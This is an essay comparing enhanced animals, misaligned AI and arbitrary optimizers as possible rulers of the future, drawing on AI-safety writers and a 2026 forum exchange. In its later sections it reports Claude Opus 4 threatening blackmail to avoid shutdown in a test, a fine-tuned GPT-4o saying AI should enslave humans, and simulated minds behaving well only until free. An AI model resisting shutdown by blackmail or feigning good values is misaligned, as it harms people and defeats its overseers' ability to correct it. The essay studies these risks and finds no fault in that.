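Some missing goods have substitutes. If enhanced dolphins composed patterns of echoes instead of music, their world would score near zero for "music" but might get full marks for "beauty". The more broadly we describe human goods, the less an animal's future will seem to lack. But a description can be broad enough to include things that aren't worthwhile, as "having an enjoyable hobby" would include watching captives fight for fun.

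Welfarist views hold that only the welfare of individuals matters, which makes the list much shorter. Hedonism, the simplest of these views, counts only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. A hedonist could agree that Yudkowsky's mind without boredom would replay one blissful moment forever, but see nothing wrong with that. LessWrong also allows that only some of the things people value may be morally relevant, and that these could form a fairly simple set. On such a view, a large population of happy chimpanzees would be good whether or not they cared about justice.

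But it might still fall far short of the best possible future. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view "easygoing" if many different futures come close to the best one, and "fussy" if few do. Utilitarianism that adds up everyone's happiness is very fussy, because to get most of the possible happiness, a civilisation would have to use nearly all the resources it could reach, and use them for whatever produces happiness most efficiently. On this view, a galaxy of flourishing lives could be billions of times better than a single solar system of them, and ordinary chimpanzees are unlikely to be the most efficient way to produce happiness.

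A future can be good even if it achieves only a small share of the possible value. MacAskill and Moorhouse give extinction a value of 0 and the best feasible future a value of 1, so a future worth 0.1 is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. On this scale, a planet of contented chimpanzees could score close to 0 because the best future is so vast, and still be wonderful for those who lived there. Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that we would not even mourn the loss of such a future. This is plausible for a universe of paperclips, but much less so for one in which animals have friends and play.

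### When almost right is worse than completely wrong

None of the models above can produce a total below zero, so they cannot represent a future worse than extinction. A mind that shares only some of our values might create one. Sotala and Gloor, in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), argue that the risk of suffering on an enormous scale is comparable to the risk of extinction in severity and probability.

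Brian Tomasik, writing on the website Reducing Suffering, calls an AI with almost the right values a "near miss". In his simplest example, an AI has a perfect description of what humans value, but a sign error makes it minimise those values instead of maximising them. It would fill the galaxies with torment, and the better it understood us, the more effectively it would do so. In a milder example, an AI asked to create as many happy minds as possible gets the design slightly wrong, and the minds suffer from depression or anxiety. A paperclip maximiser would be less likely to cause either outcome, because its goal is not to make minds that feel.

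In an animal, ordinary hostility can have an effect similar to a reversed sign. Byrnes proposes that humans have a circuit that makes an enemy's pleasure feel bad. If chimpanzees have it too, an enhanced chimpanzee might want its enemies to suffer. Chimpanzees already punish partners that steal from them, and a superintelligent one could keep a thief alive for centuries to go on punishing it.

A caring mind could also cause suffering as a means to something else. A dolphin that wanted mates might hold them captive, as males at Shark Bay do for weeks at a time. Even kindness can lead to suffering. Tomasik describes a Buddhist tradition of freeing animals that has become a business in some places, where hunters trap birds for people to buy and release, then trap them again. An enhanced magpie that loved feeding the hungry might make sure there were always hungry birds to feed.

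How much is lost depends partly on how much weight suffering deserves. MacAskill roughly estimates that a unit of suffering should count for perhaps four to ten times as much as a unit of happiness. If the right figure is ten, a chimpanzee civilisation with one unit of suffering for every ten units of happiness would be no better than an empty world. If it is four, the same would be true of a civilisation with one unit of suffering for every four of happiness.

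For someone who cares only about reducing suffering, even a small chance of deliberate cruelty could outweigh everything else. Tomasik supposes that the future will contain about a millionth of the suffering it could contain. If so, avoiding a greater than one-in-a-million chance of a maximally cruel ruler would matter more than preventing all the suffering otherwise expected. He calls this calculation simplistic, and few cruel animals would want to maximise suffering everywhere. A vengeful chimpanzee, for example, would probably want only its enemies to suffer.

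Tomasik is also unsure that near misses are worse overall. A paperclip maximiser might simulate suffering animals because this was useful for its work, and nothing in its goals would count against doing so. A mind with some sympathy might at least avoid causing the worst agony. He thinks basic human instincts protect future generations of people from the most terrible changes in values, and apes may have some of the same protection. Sharing some of our values therefore makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely.

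### Respect for minds with other values

Even if a dolphin civilisation valued things that seem pointless to us, that wouldn't mean we should stop it. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024), Carlsmith argues that respect for agents with different values is itself a human value. ("Clippy" is a nickname for the paperclip maximiser.) Being nice, in his sense, includes giving some weight to what others want just because they want it, even if we see no point in it.

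Carlsmith imagines a group of people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They obey the law, treat others kindly and keep their boxes of paperclips in their own garages. Most people would find this odd but would no more interfere with them than with a stamp collector. Carlsmith likewise thinks that someone who woke up among peaceful aliens devoted to paperclips should mostly leave the aliens alone, even if that person had the power to take over.

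Carlsmith then supposes that the paperclip-lovers prosper, honestly acquire most of the world's wealth and eventually use most of the universe for paperclips. Everyone else keeps a generous share and remains safe. He would still regard this as a "catastrophic waste", but he thinks it very different from killing everyone and taking their property. It is more like two countries competing to settle empty land than like an invasion.

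How an enhanced animal treats others matters more than which goods it shares with humans. Dolphins that filled distant galaxies with echo patterns and left humans alone would be like Carlsmith's paperclip-lovers, and we would have no right to attack them for it. A chimpanzee that killed people for their land would be an invader, even if it loved its friends. Carlsmith's tolerance also excludes torture and slavery, even on the offender's own property, so it would not cover dolphins that kept captives.

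Carlsmith extends the argument to who should have a say in the future. Yudkowsky once proposed that a superintelligence should carry out humanity's extrapolated values, meaning what people would want if they knew more and had reflected longer. Carlsmith thinks that if we already shared the world with intelligent AIs that mattered morally, it would be hard to justify leaving them out just because they were not human. The same would presumably apply to enhanced dolphins living alongside us.

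Nate Soares, who thinks that broad human kindness evolved largely by accident, does not think it is parochial to prefer human values. He hopes that humans will one day meet strange aliens, and thinks we should treat them well even if they would happily kill us, but he points out that this goodwill comes from our own values. We have no standard outside all minds by which to judge every set of values equally good, and if we gave up our own values to be fair to everyone, we would also give up the value we place on fairness.

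Soares gives the example of ant-like aliens that are about to wipe out a weaker species. Someone who cares about all minds should care about the aliens but also protect their victims, and should not compromise with the aliens by caring any less about the victims. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys, so the same problem could arise on Earth. Respecting an enhanced chimpanzee would not require us to let it decide what happens to every monkey.

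This answers the charge of parochialism well, but it defends what human values could become more than how people now behave. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the suffering of farmed animals may cancel out most or all of the gains in human welfare over recent centuries. A pig would have little reason to prefer a human ruler to a chimpanzee one unless the human had come to care about pigs.

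## Would an enhanced animal be less bad than an arbitrary optimizer?

A chimpanzee ruler would probably be worse for people than a human one, but the alternative may not be a human. It may be an arbitrary optimizer, such as a machine that turns the planet into paperclips. A future shaped by the chimpanzee could be much worse than a good human one and still be better than the optimizer's.

The argument for preferring the animal has four premises:

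- Evolved social minds have some ends in common with humans.
- Some of these ends survive enhancement.
- A future that reflects some human values is better than one that reflects none.
- The futures in which an animal ruler causes great suffering do not outweigh the good ones.

There is good evidence that social animals share some ends with humans, at least attachment, play and care of the young. The evidence is much weaker for fairness, and there is hardly any for concern about outsiders. A typical octopus seems to share little with us except perhaps play.

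Whether these ends would survive enhancement depends on the method and the order of the steps. An emulated bonobo would at least start with a bonobo's motives. But a motive can survive in a worthless form. For example, a magpie's urge to feed its flock could become a mere desire for open beaks.

On most ways of combining goods, a mind that shares some human values is better than one that shares none. It is no better if goods multiply, as MacAskill suggests, and one is missing completely. Still, few people would be indifferent between a planet of chimpanzees that love their friends and a planet of paperclips. The premise about suffering is the most doubtful of the four, because a mind that cares about others can also want to hurt them.

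Even if all four premises are true, the people alive today might not benefit. An enhanced chimpanzee could kill everyone to take our land, just as a machine could to use our atoms. The argument is about how much value the future would contain, whoever lived in it.

### Soares's odds for a random alien

In 2022 Nate Soares put numbers on a similar comparison. He imagined that a random alien species arrives tomorrow, takes over the part of the universe that humans could have reached, and uses it for its own goals. These aliens have already built superintelligent AI that does what they want. He compared this with a misaligned AI, which people build but whose goals differ from what they would ideally want. "About 0" in the table means less than 0.5%.

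| Outcome | Meaning | Random alien (odds) | Random alien (chance) | Misaligned AI (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 1 | 1% | About 0 |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the universe with glorious human civilisations | 1 | 1% | About 0 |
| Pretty good | At least as good as filling it with lives like those of fairly happy people in 2022 | 40 | 43% | About 0 |
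| Conscious, little worth | No worse than an empty universe, with a lot of experience | 20 | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious, little worth | No worse than an empty universe, with little or no experience | 25 | 27% | 90% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 5 | 5% | About 0 |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | About 0 | About 0 | About 0 |

Soares's odds for the alien add up to 92, and 42 of these are for outcomes that are pretty good or better. So he gives the alien about a 46% chance of such a future and the misaligned AI almost none. But he also gives the alien about a 5% chance of a future worse than nothing.

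These odds favour the alien over the machine unless we judge a weak dystopia to be more than about eight times as bad as a pretty good future is good. Suppose we count every outcome from "pretty good" upwards as 1, futures of little worth as 0, and a weak dystopia as −*d*. The alien's future is then worth (42 − 5*d*)/92 on average, which is positive if *d* is below 8.4.

Soares stresses that his numbers are rough guesses. He favours the alien mainly because evolution shaped its values, as it shaped ours. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, whereas AI developers reward a system for doing well at tasks they have chosen. Soares expects the goals this training produces to overlap much less with human ones. He also thinks it quite possible that humans and aliens have almost nothing in common, since we have only one example of an intelligent species to generalise from.

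A future can be "pretty good" on this scale without containing any humans. Soares guesses that most aliens would not be happy to meet us, and that many would trade with us only because we were too strong to kill.

### When the alien is an Earth mammal

Unlike Soares's alien, a chimpanzee shares recent ancestors with us, and we can be much surer that it has feelings. Soares thinks that probably few advanced alien species are sentient. He puts the odds of many being sentient at 1:2 or 1:3, and gives perhaps a one-in-four chance that his whole picture is badly wrong.

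His reason is that human consciousness may depend on an accident of our evolution. He imagines that people always silently tell themselves "I sneezed" after sneezing, and that this is what matters morally. Dogs sneeze for the same evolutionary reasons as we do, but this would not show that they tell themselves anything. Similarly, an alien might flinch from a flame without having whatever makes burns hurt for us.

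This warning is fair about aliens but less persuasive about chimpanzees. They would have inherited the effects of any such accident too, unless it happened in the fairly short time since our ancestors separated from theirs. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which hundreds of researchers have signed since 2024, finds strong scientific support for consciousness in mammals and birds, and at least a realistic possibility of it in octopuses.

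We can crudely adjust Soares's odds by removing the unconscious futures, which leaves a total of 67. The chance of a pretty good future or better then rises from 46% to 63%, and the chance of one worse than nothing rises from 5% to 7%. The ratio between the two chances stays the same.

The 63% is surely too high for a lone chimpanzee. Soares's aliens had built a civilisation and invented superintelligence without destroying themselves, so they could presumably cooperate and plan carefully. A chimpanzee enhanced by scientists would have done neither. If the scientists used brain emulation, its consciousness would also depend on whether a computer simulation can feel anything.

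If an enhanced animal ruled a universe with trillions of inhabitants, its own feelings would matter very little. Its sentience would matter mainly because a social animal wants company and would probably want companions that feel. A superintelligent chimpanzee might therefore fill its world with conscious chimpanzees, while a superintelligent octopus might not want anyone else around.

### Is indifference safer than partial sympathy?

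Someone who mainly wants to prevent suffering could accept all of this and still prefer the paperclip maximiser, which would kill everyone but would not aim to hurt anyone. By Soares's estimates, the alien is more than ten times as likely as the misaligned AI to create a weak dystopia. Soares admits that a random alien's world might tend to be worse than a random AI's because the alien cares about more of the same things as we do. He guesses that this overlap is good on balance because he thinks sadistic aliens are rare, but he notes that humans prove a species can be both sentient and sadistic.

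Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor give a reason to doubt that an indifferent machine would be safe. A superintelligence might need huge numbers of robots or programs to work for it. Pain evolved because it guides animals' behaviour, and it may be the simplest way to do that. If workers that could feel pain were more efficient, a paperclip maximiser would have no reason to avoid building them. Humans have some sympathy partly because our ancestors needed one another, but a machine with no equals might never develop it.

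How serious this danger is depends on how complex something must be to suffer. If very simple programs can feel pain, a paperclip maximiser could hardly avoid creating them. If suffering requires something more complicated, such as a detailed model of oneself, suffering workers might be rare.

A chimpanzee ruler would need workers too. If it did not regard them as companions, it could be as indifferent to their pain as a paperclip maximiser. So it poses much of the same risk of accidental suffering, and it might also want revenge. But it might pity workers that cried out or looked like chimpanzees, which a paperclip maximiser never would.

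Chimpanzees do not seem especially spiteful. In experiments, they punished thieves but did not usually spoil a meal that they couldn't have themselves. Wild chimpanzees kill to get rid of rivals, not to keep them in pain. This suggests that an enhanced chimpanzee would be less likely to torture others on a huge scale, but it is weak evidence about an animal that could do whatever it liked.

The enhanced chimpanzee therefore still seems the better choice for someone who gives happiness and suffering similar weight. But someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters far more than anything else has good reason to doubt this. For them, the answer depends mostly on whether a paperclip maximiser would create workers that suffer, which nobody knows.

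### The January 2026 exchange

The discussion about the dolphin, the octopus and the chimpanzee took place on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. The AI company Anthropic had just published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI, Claude, to have. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that there was approximately no chance of Claude steering humanity towards a glorious future if it were in charge. Another participant asked him about a series of other minds to find out which ones he thought would have a chance.

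Habryka expected a glorious future if he uploaded himself and then cautiously became more intelligent, with time to reflect. He also expected a good result from enhancing a random human by a reasonable method. His best guess was that enhancing a dolphin or a chimpanzee would turn out "quite bad", partly because a dolphin probably has no preferences about how to become smarter, so the outcome would depend heavily on the path its enhancers chose.

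Habryka was about 75% confident in a more specific guess, that humans would not be very happy with a world that was as good as possible by the animal's standards. People could be unhappy with a world of superintelligent dolphins and still find it far better than a world of paperclips. He was comparing these minds with a glorious future, so his answer does not settle whether a dolphin would be better than an arbitrary optimizer.

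Habryka gives several reasons for trusting humans. He argues that if scientists choose one person to upload, that person has good reason to share the future with everyone the scientists could have chosen instead. Nobody knows beforehand who will be chosen, so each person would gain from an agreement that the winner will share. Habryka thinks such considerations also gave humans deep instincts for justice and fairness, which could grow into concern for everyone. He adds that most people live good lives and care for their families when they can, and that much of the harm they do comes from scarcity.

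The point about scarcity applies fairly well to chimpanzees. They often kill neighbours whose land they can use, and a ruler with unlimited resources would have less reason to do so. The argument for sharing applies less well, because an ordinary chimpanzee cannot agree to anything about a future upload. An enhanced one would understand the argument, but might conclude that it had to share only with other chimpanzees. Apart from resentment at theft, chimpanzees have shown few clear signs of an instinct for fairness.

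Another commenter in the discussion ranked possible rulers from best to worst:

1. a very careful humanity;
2. the best or most careful human;
3. a random philosophy professor;
4. a random human;
5. an octopus or chimpanzee civilisation that became wise enough not to destroy itself with AI;
6. an individual octopus or chimpanzee;
7. Claude.

The commenter felt that each step down would be "a real tragedy", but was unsure how bad the last few would be and expected a lot of variation within each group. The ranking is an intuition about roughly how many ethical questions each ruler would get right, not an estimate of the probability of a good future.

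Ranking a civilisation above an individual is reasonable, especially if the civilisation has already shown some wisdom. Grouping octopuses with chimpanzees is harder to justify. Chimpanzees form friendships and sometimes help one another, whereas most octopuses live alone, so there is more reason to expect love from an enhanced chimpanzee. There is also more reason to expect organised hostility from it, since chimpanzees fight over territory in groups, and this might make it the more dangerous of the two.

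### Would an animal civilisation leave room for humans?

The same commenter suggested that an advanced octopus civilisation might keep a vast nature reserve for humans, which would make its future at least a bit good. This would be a clear advantage over a paperclip maximiser, which would eventually try to use every atom.

A reserve for humans would use very little energy. The Earth receives less than one two-billionth of the Sun's energy, so octopuses that used all the rest could leave our planet alone and hardly notice. But they would still need a reason to do so. They could use the same energy to create other minds, and the number of possible minds as clever as ours is enormous. If they gave equal weight to every mind they could create, it would be strange for them to set aside any energy for humans in particular.

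The hope for a reserve therefore depends on whether they would give special weight to beings that already exist. Philosophers call this a person-affecting view. Someone who holds it judges an action by how it affects particular individuals, and gives little or no weight to creating happy new ones. Humans often act as if they hold this view. We spend large sums on saving giant pandas, although engineers may one day be able to design animals that people like even more.

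Some animals may have the beginnings of this attitude. A zebra finch that has lost its mate is not calmed by a new female, so it evidently does not treat potential partners as interchangeable. But its attachment is to its own mate, and an enhanced finch might still see humans as interchangeable, or see none of them as worth keeping.

The commenter thought that failing to give existing beings this special weight is probably common even among social species, and that perhaps 1% of individuals from such species would be enduringly nice. On that guess, enhancing one random animal from such a species would give humans a 1% chance of a nice ruler, whereas a civilisation of millions would include tens of thousands of nice individuals. If resources were shared equally, those individuals would have enough to set aside a reserve the size of the Earth many times over, provided the others let them.

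Humans would also have to survive until the animals were rich and thoughtful enough to want a reserve. European explorers first recorded Steller's sea cow, a huge, harmless relative of the manatee, in 1741. Hunters had killed the last known one by 1768, more than a century before the United States created Yellowstone, its first national park. An animal civilisation might cause our extinction and later regret it.

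It might also see us as a threat, because people who had built one superintelligence could build another. A cautious ruler would therefore watch the reserve closely and probably forbid advanced computers. Life there could still be pleasant, with friends, music and good food, but humans would have no say in what happened anywhere else.

### Is real AI an arbitrary optimizer?

Today's AI systems may not be arbitrary optimizers. Developers first train a language model to predict vast amounts of human writing, including love letters, court judgments and arguments about what makes life worthwhile. They then train it further to behave in certain ways. An octopus has had no such training, and its ancestors lived mostly alone.

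Some developers try to give their models good values. According to *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, Claude uses the constitution to write training material for future versions, including conversations in which the constitution might matter and rankings of possible answers. People enhancing a chimpanzee could try something similar, but the animal would already have strong motives of its own.

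In 2025, Saffron Huang and colleagues at Anthropic studied more than 300,000 conversations between Claude and real users, and identified 3,307 values that Claude expressed, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. These are far closer to human values than anything an octopus displays. However, the most common ones are those of a good employee, and they do not show what Claude would do with absolute power.

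Other experiments suggest that these values can be shallow. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained nothing about ethics. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to selected unrelated questions about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

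The retrained model behaved like a film villain, which is a recognisably human way to be bad, rather than developing a strange new goal like counting grains of sand. This is evidence that training on human writing gives a model human traits, including our vices. A powerful AI of this kind might be more like a cruel animal than a paperclip maximiser, so its resemblance to humans should not be very comforting to people worried about suffering.

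Also in 2025, Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies as email assistants in fictional firms. In one test, which the researchers designed to leave few options besides blackmail, Claude Opus 4 read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Although the model usually talked about honesty and care, it threatened to reveal the affair in 96% of trials. Several rival models did much the same.

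Claude Opus 4 also behaved oddly when Anthropic let two copies talk to each other freely, with no task to do. The conversations nearly always turned to consciousness, usually moved on to effusive thanks and spiritual poetry, and often ended in strings of emojis or near silence. People might find a future like this peaceful but empty, much like the one Yudkowsky expects from a mind that never gets bored. As far as Anthropic knew, nobody had trained the model to want such conversations, so a model's tendencies can surprise even its makers.

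Habryka thinks the appearance of human values in Claude is deeply misleading. He calls Claude "a bizarre alien mind with crazily alien preferences", and argues that people have only a very limited ability to inspect or change those preferences. People cannot inspect human preferences well either, but an enhanced human would start with them, so nobody would need to know exactly what they were to preserve them. Claude's makers have to put the right preferences in, and Habryka doubts that they could do this well enough for Claude to reach the same conclusions as humans after thousands of years of reflection and self-modification.

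His argument is strongest about what a model would do after such changes. Claude's opinions can be unstable even within one conversation. A participant in the January discussion had Claude Opus 4.5 read critics who think Anthropic's work makes human extinction more likely. Claude gave them a 30–40% chance of being right, but said in the same answer that they were probably more right than wrong. When the participant pointed out the contradiction, Claude chose the second opinion. Although people contradict themselves too, most would not reconsider whether their employer endangered humanity after so little prompting.

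A commenter in another online discussion took the opposite view, saying they would rather have a being with Claude Opus's morality rule the world than a random human. They pointed out that nobody knows how well human morality would extend to completely unfamiliar situations. This is a reasonable doubt about humans, but it applies at least as much to Claude, whose apparent morality has been tested much less.

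So a trained AI belongs somewhere between the evolved animal and the arbitrary optimizer, but exactly where is very uncertain. It has learned far more about human values than an octopus has, and it often acts on them. But the octopus's few motives have been stable for millions of years, while a short period of extra training can change a model's character. On present evidence, the octopus is also more likely to be conscious, although this would matter less if the AI aimed for a world full of conscious beings.

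The social animals are harder to rank against trained AI. A bonobo's affection for its friends is probably more deeply rooted than anything in Claude's character, but a bonobo has no known concern for humanity, while Claude at least says it has some. Claude would be the better choice if that concern is real and would survive an increase in power, but the bonobo would probably be better if the concern is only a role Claude plays.

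### Could unaligned AI be a worthy successor?

Paul Christiano asked in 2018 when people should be content to let an unaligned AI inherit the universe. He called an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 90% chance of an aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction is worth nothing, a good successor's future must be worth more than 90% as much as an aligned AI's. This is a far higher standard than being better than a paperclip maximizer, and few enhanced animals would probably meet it.

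Christiano was very unsure how much an unaligned AI's flourishing would be worth in itself. He guessed that it might recover 25% of the expected value that people would lose by building such an AI, but he thought that more reflection could lower this to zero or raise it above 90%. He thought that perhaps the most important question in moral philosophy at the time was which AIs would be good successors.

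Christiano's main example was a simulated evolved civilisation, which is close to an enhanced animal species. Programmers would simulate the Earth, restarting until evolution produced intelligent creatures with a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. They would then show these creatures the real world and hand them control. Christiano thought the plan implausible in practice, but he found the golden rule a compelling reason to consider it, because if we were the simulated creatures, we would want the programmers to trust us.

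The programmers could first test whether the creatures were nice. Christiano suggested checking whether the creatures would give control to a simulated alien civilisation rather than risk extinction. But a civilisation that handed control to anyone would be a bad choice, since it might pass the universe on to a cruel species. The programmers would need creatures that also tested their own successors, and it could be very difficult to predict which ones would. The creatures might also realise that they were in a simulation and behave well only until they were free.

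Scientists could test a simulated chimpanzee civilisation in the same way. They already know a lot about ordinary chimpanzees, which would help, but enhanced ones might be better at deceiving them. Soares also doubts that simply copying evolution would produce decent values. He argues that developers who rewarded competing AIs for multiplying would gain almost nothing, because the AIs would lack brains like ours and the developers would get many details of the environment wrong. Starting from a real animal would avoid both problems.

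Christiano also doubted that accidental overlap between an AI's goals and ours would be worth much. He thought that if an AI wanted certain objects to exist, and these objects happened to have pleasant experiences, there would still be very little pleasure, because nobody would be trying to produce it. This seriously challenges the idea that any overlap is better than none. The argument applies to a magpie that wanted only open beaks, even if some of the beaks belonged to happy birds, but not to a chimpanzee that wanted its friends to be happy, since the chimpanzee would be trying to produce something that we value too.

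Two readers disputed the framing. One argued that if we would gladly hand the universe to an unaligned AI, it must be because the AI shares our values at some level, however it came to have them. The other thought a universe of paperclips would not be so bad, since humanity would at least have left a permanent mark on it. Few people agree with the second view, and it gives no reason to prefer paperclips to a living civilisation.

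In 2024 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that utilitarians have little reason to expect humans to create more value than unaligned AIs would. His reasons were that most people are not trying to maximise happiness, and that AIs that learn from human writing may well be conscious and share many human concepts. But most AIs may not try to maximise happiness either, so the first reason does not favour them.

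The online writer kh argues in *kh's Shortform* that if people spent a million years growing into vastly greater beings, we should expect much of their world to be valuable in ways we cannot yet see, because they would have developed it step by step using standards that grew out of ours. A video of that world would look very strange to us, as would a video of a world run by alien AIs. But the human world would probably seem more meaningful to us straight away, partly because it would continue some projects we already care about, such as research, teaching and friendship.

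An enhanced chimpanzee civilisation would continue fewer of these projects than humans would, but more than an alien AI would, because it would still have friendships and young to raise. kh also thinks that if you reflected alone for a million years, you would probably find the results of another such reflection silly, even if both started from exactly the same point. If this is right, a solitary human ruler might end up with values very far from most people's, and the gap between that ruler and a chimpanzee civilisation could be smaller than their starting points suggest.
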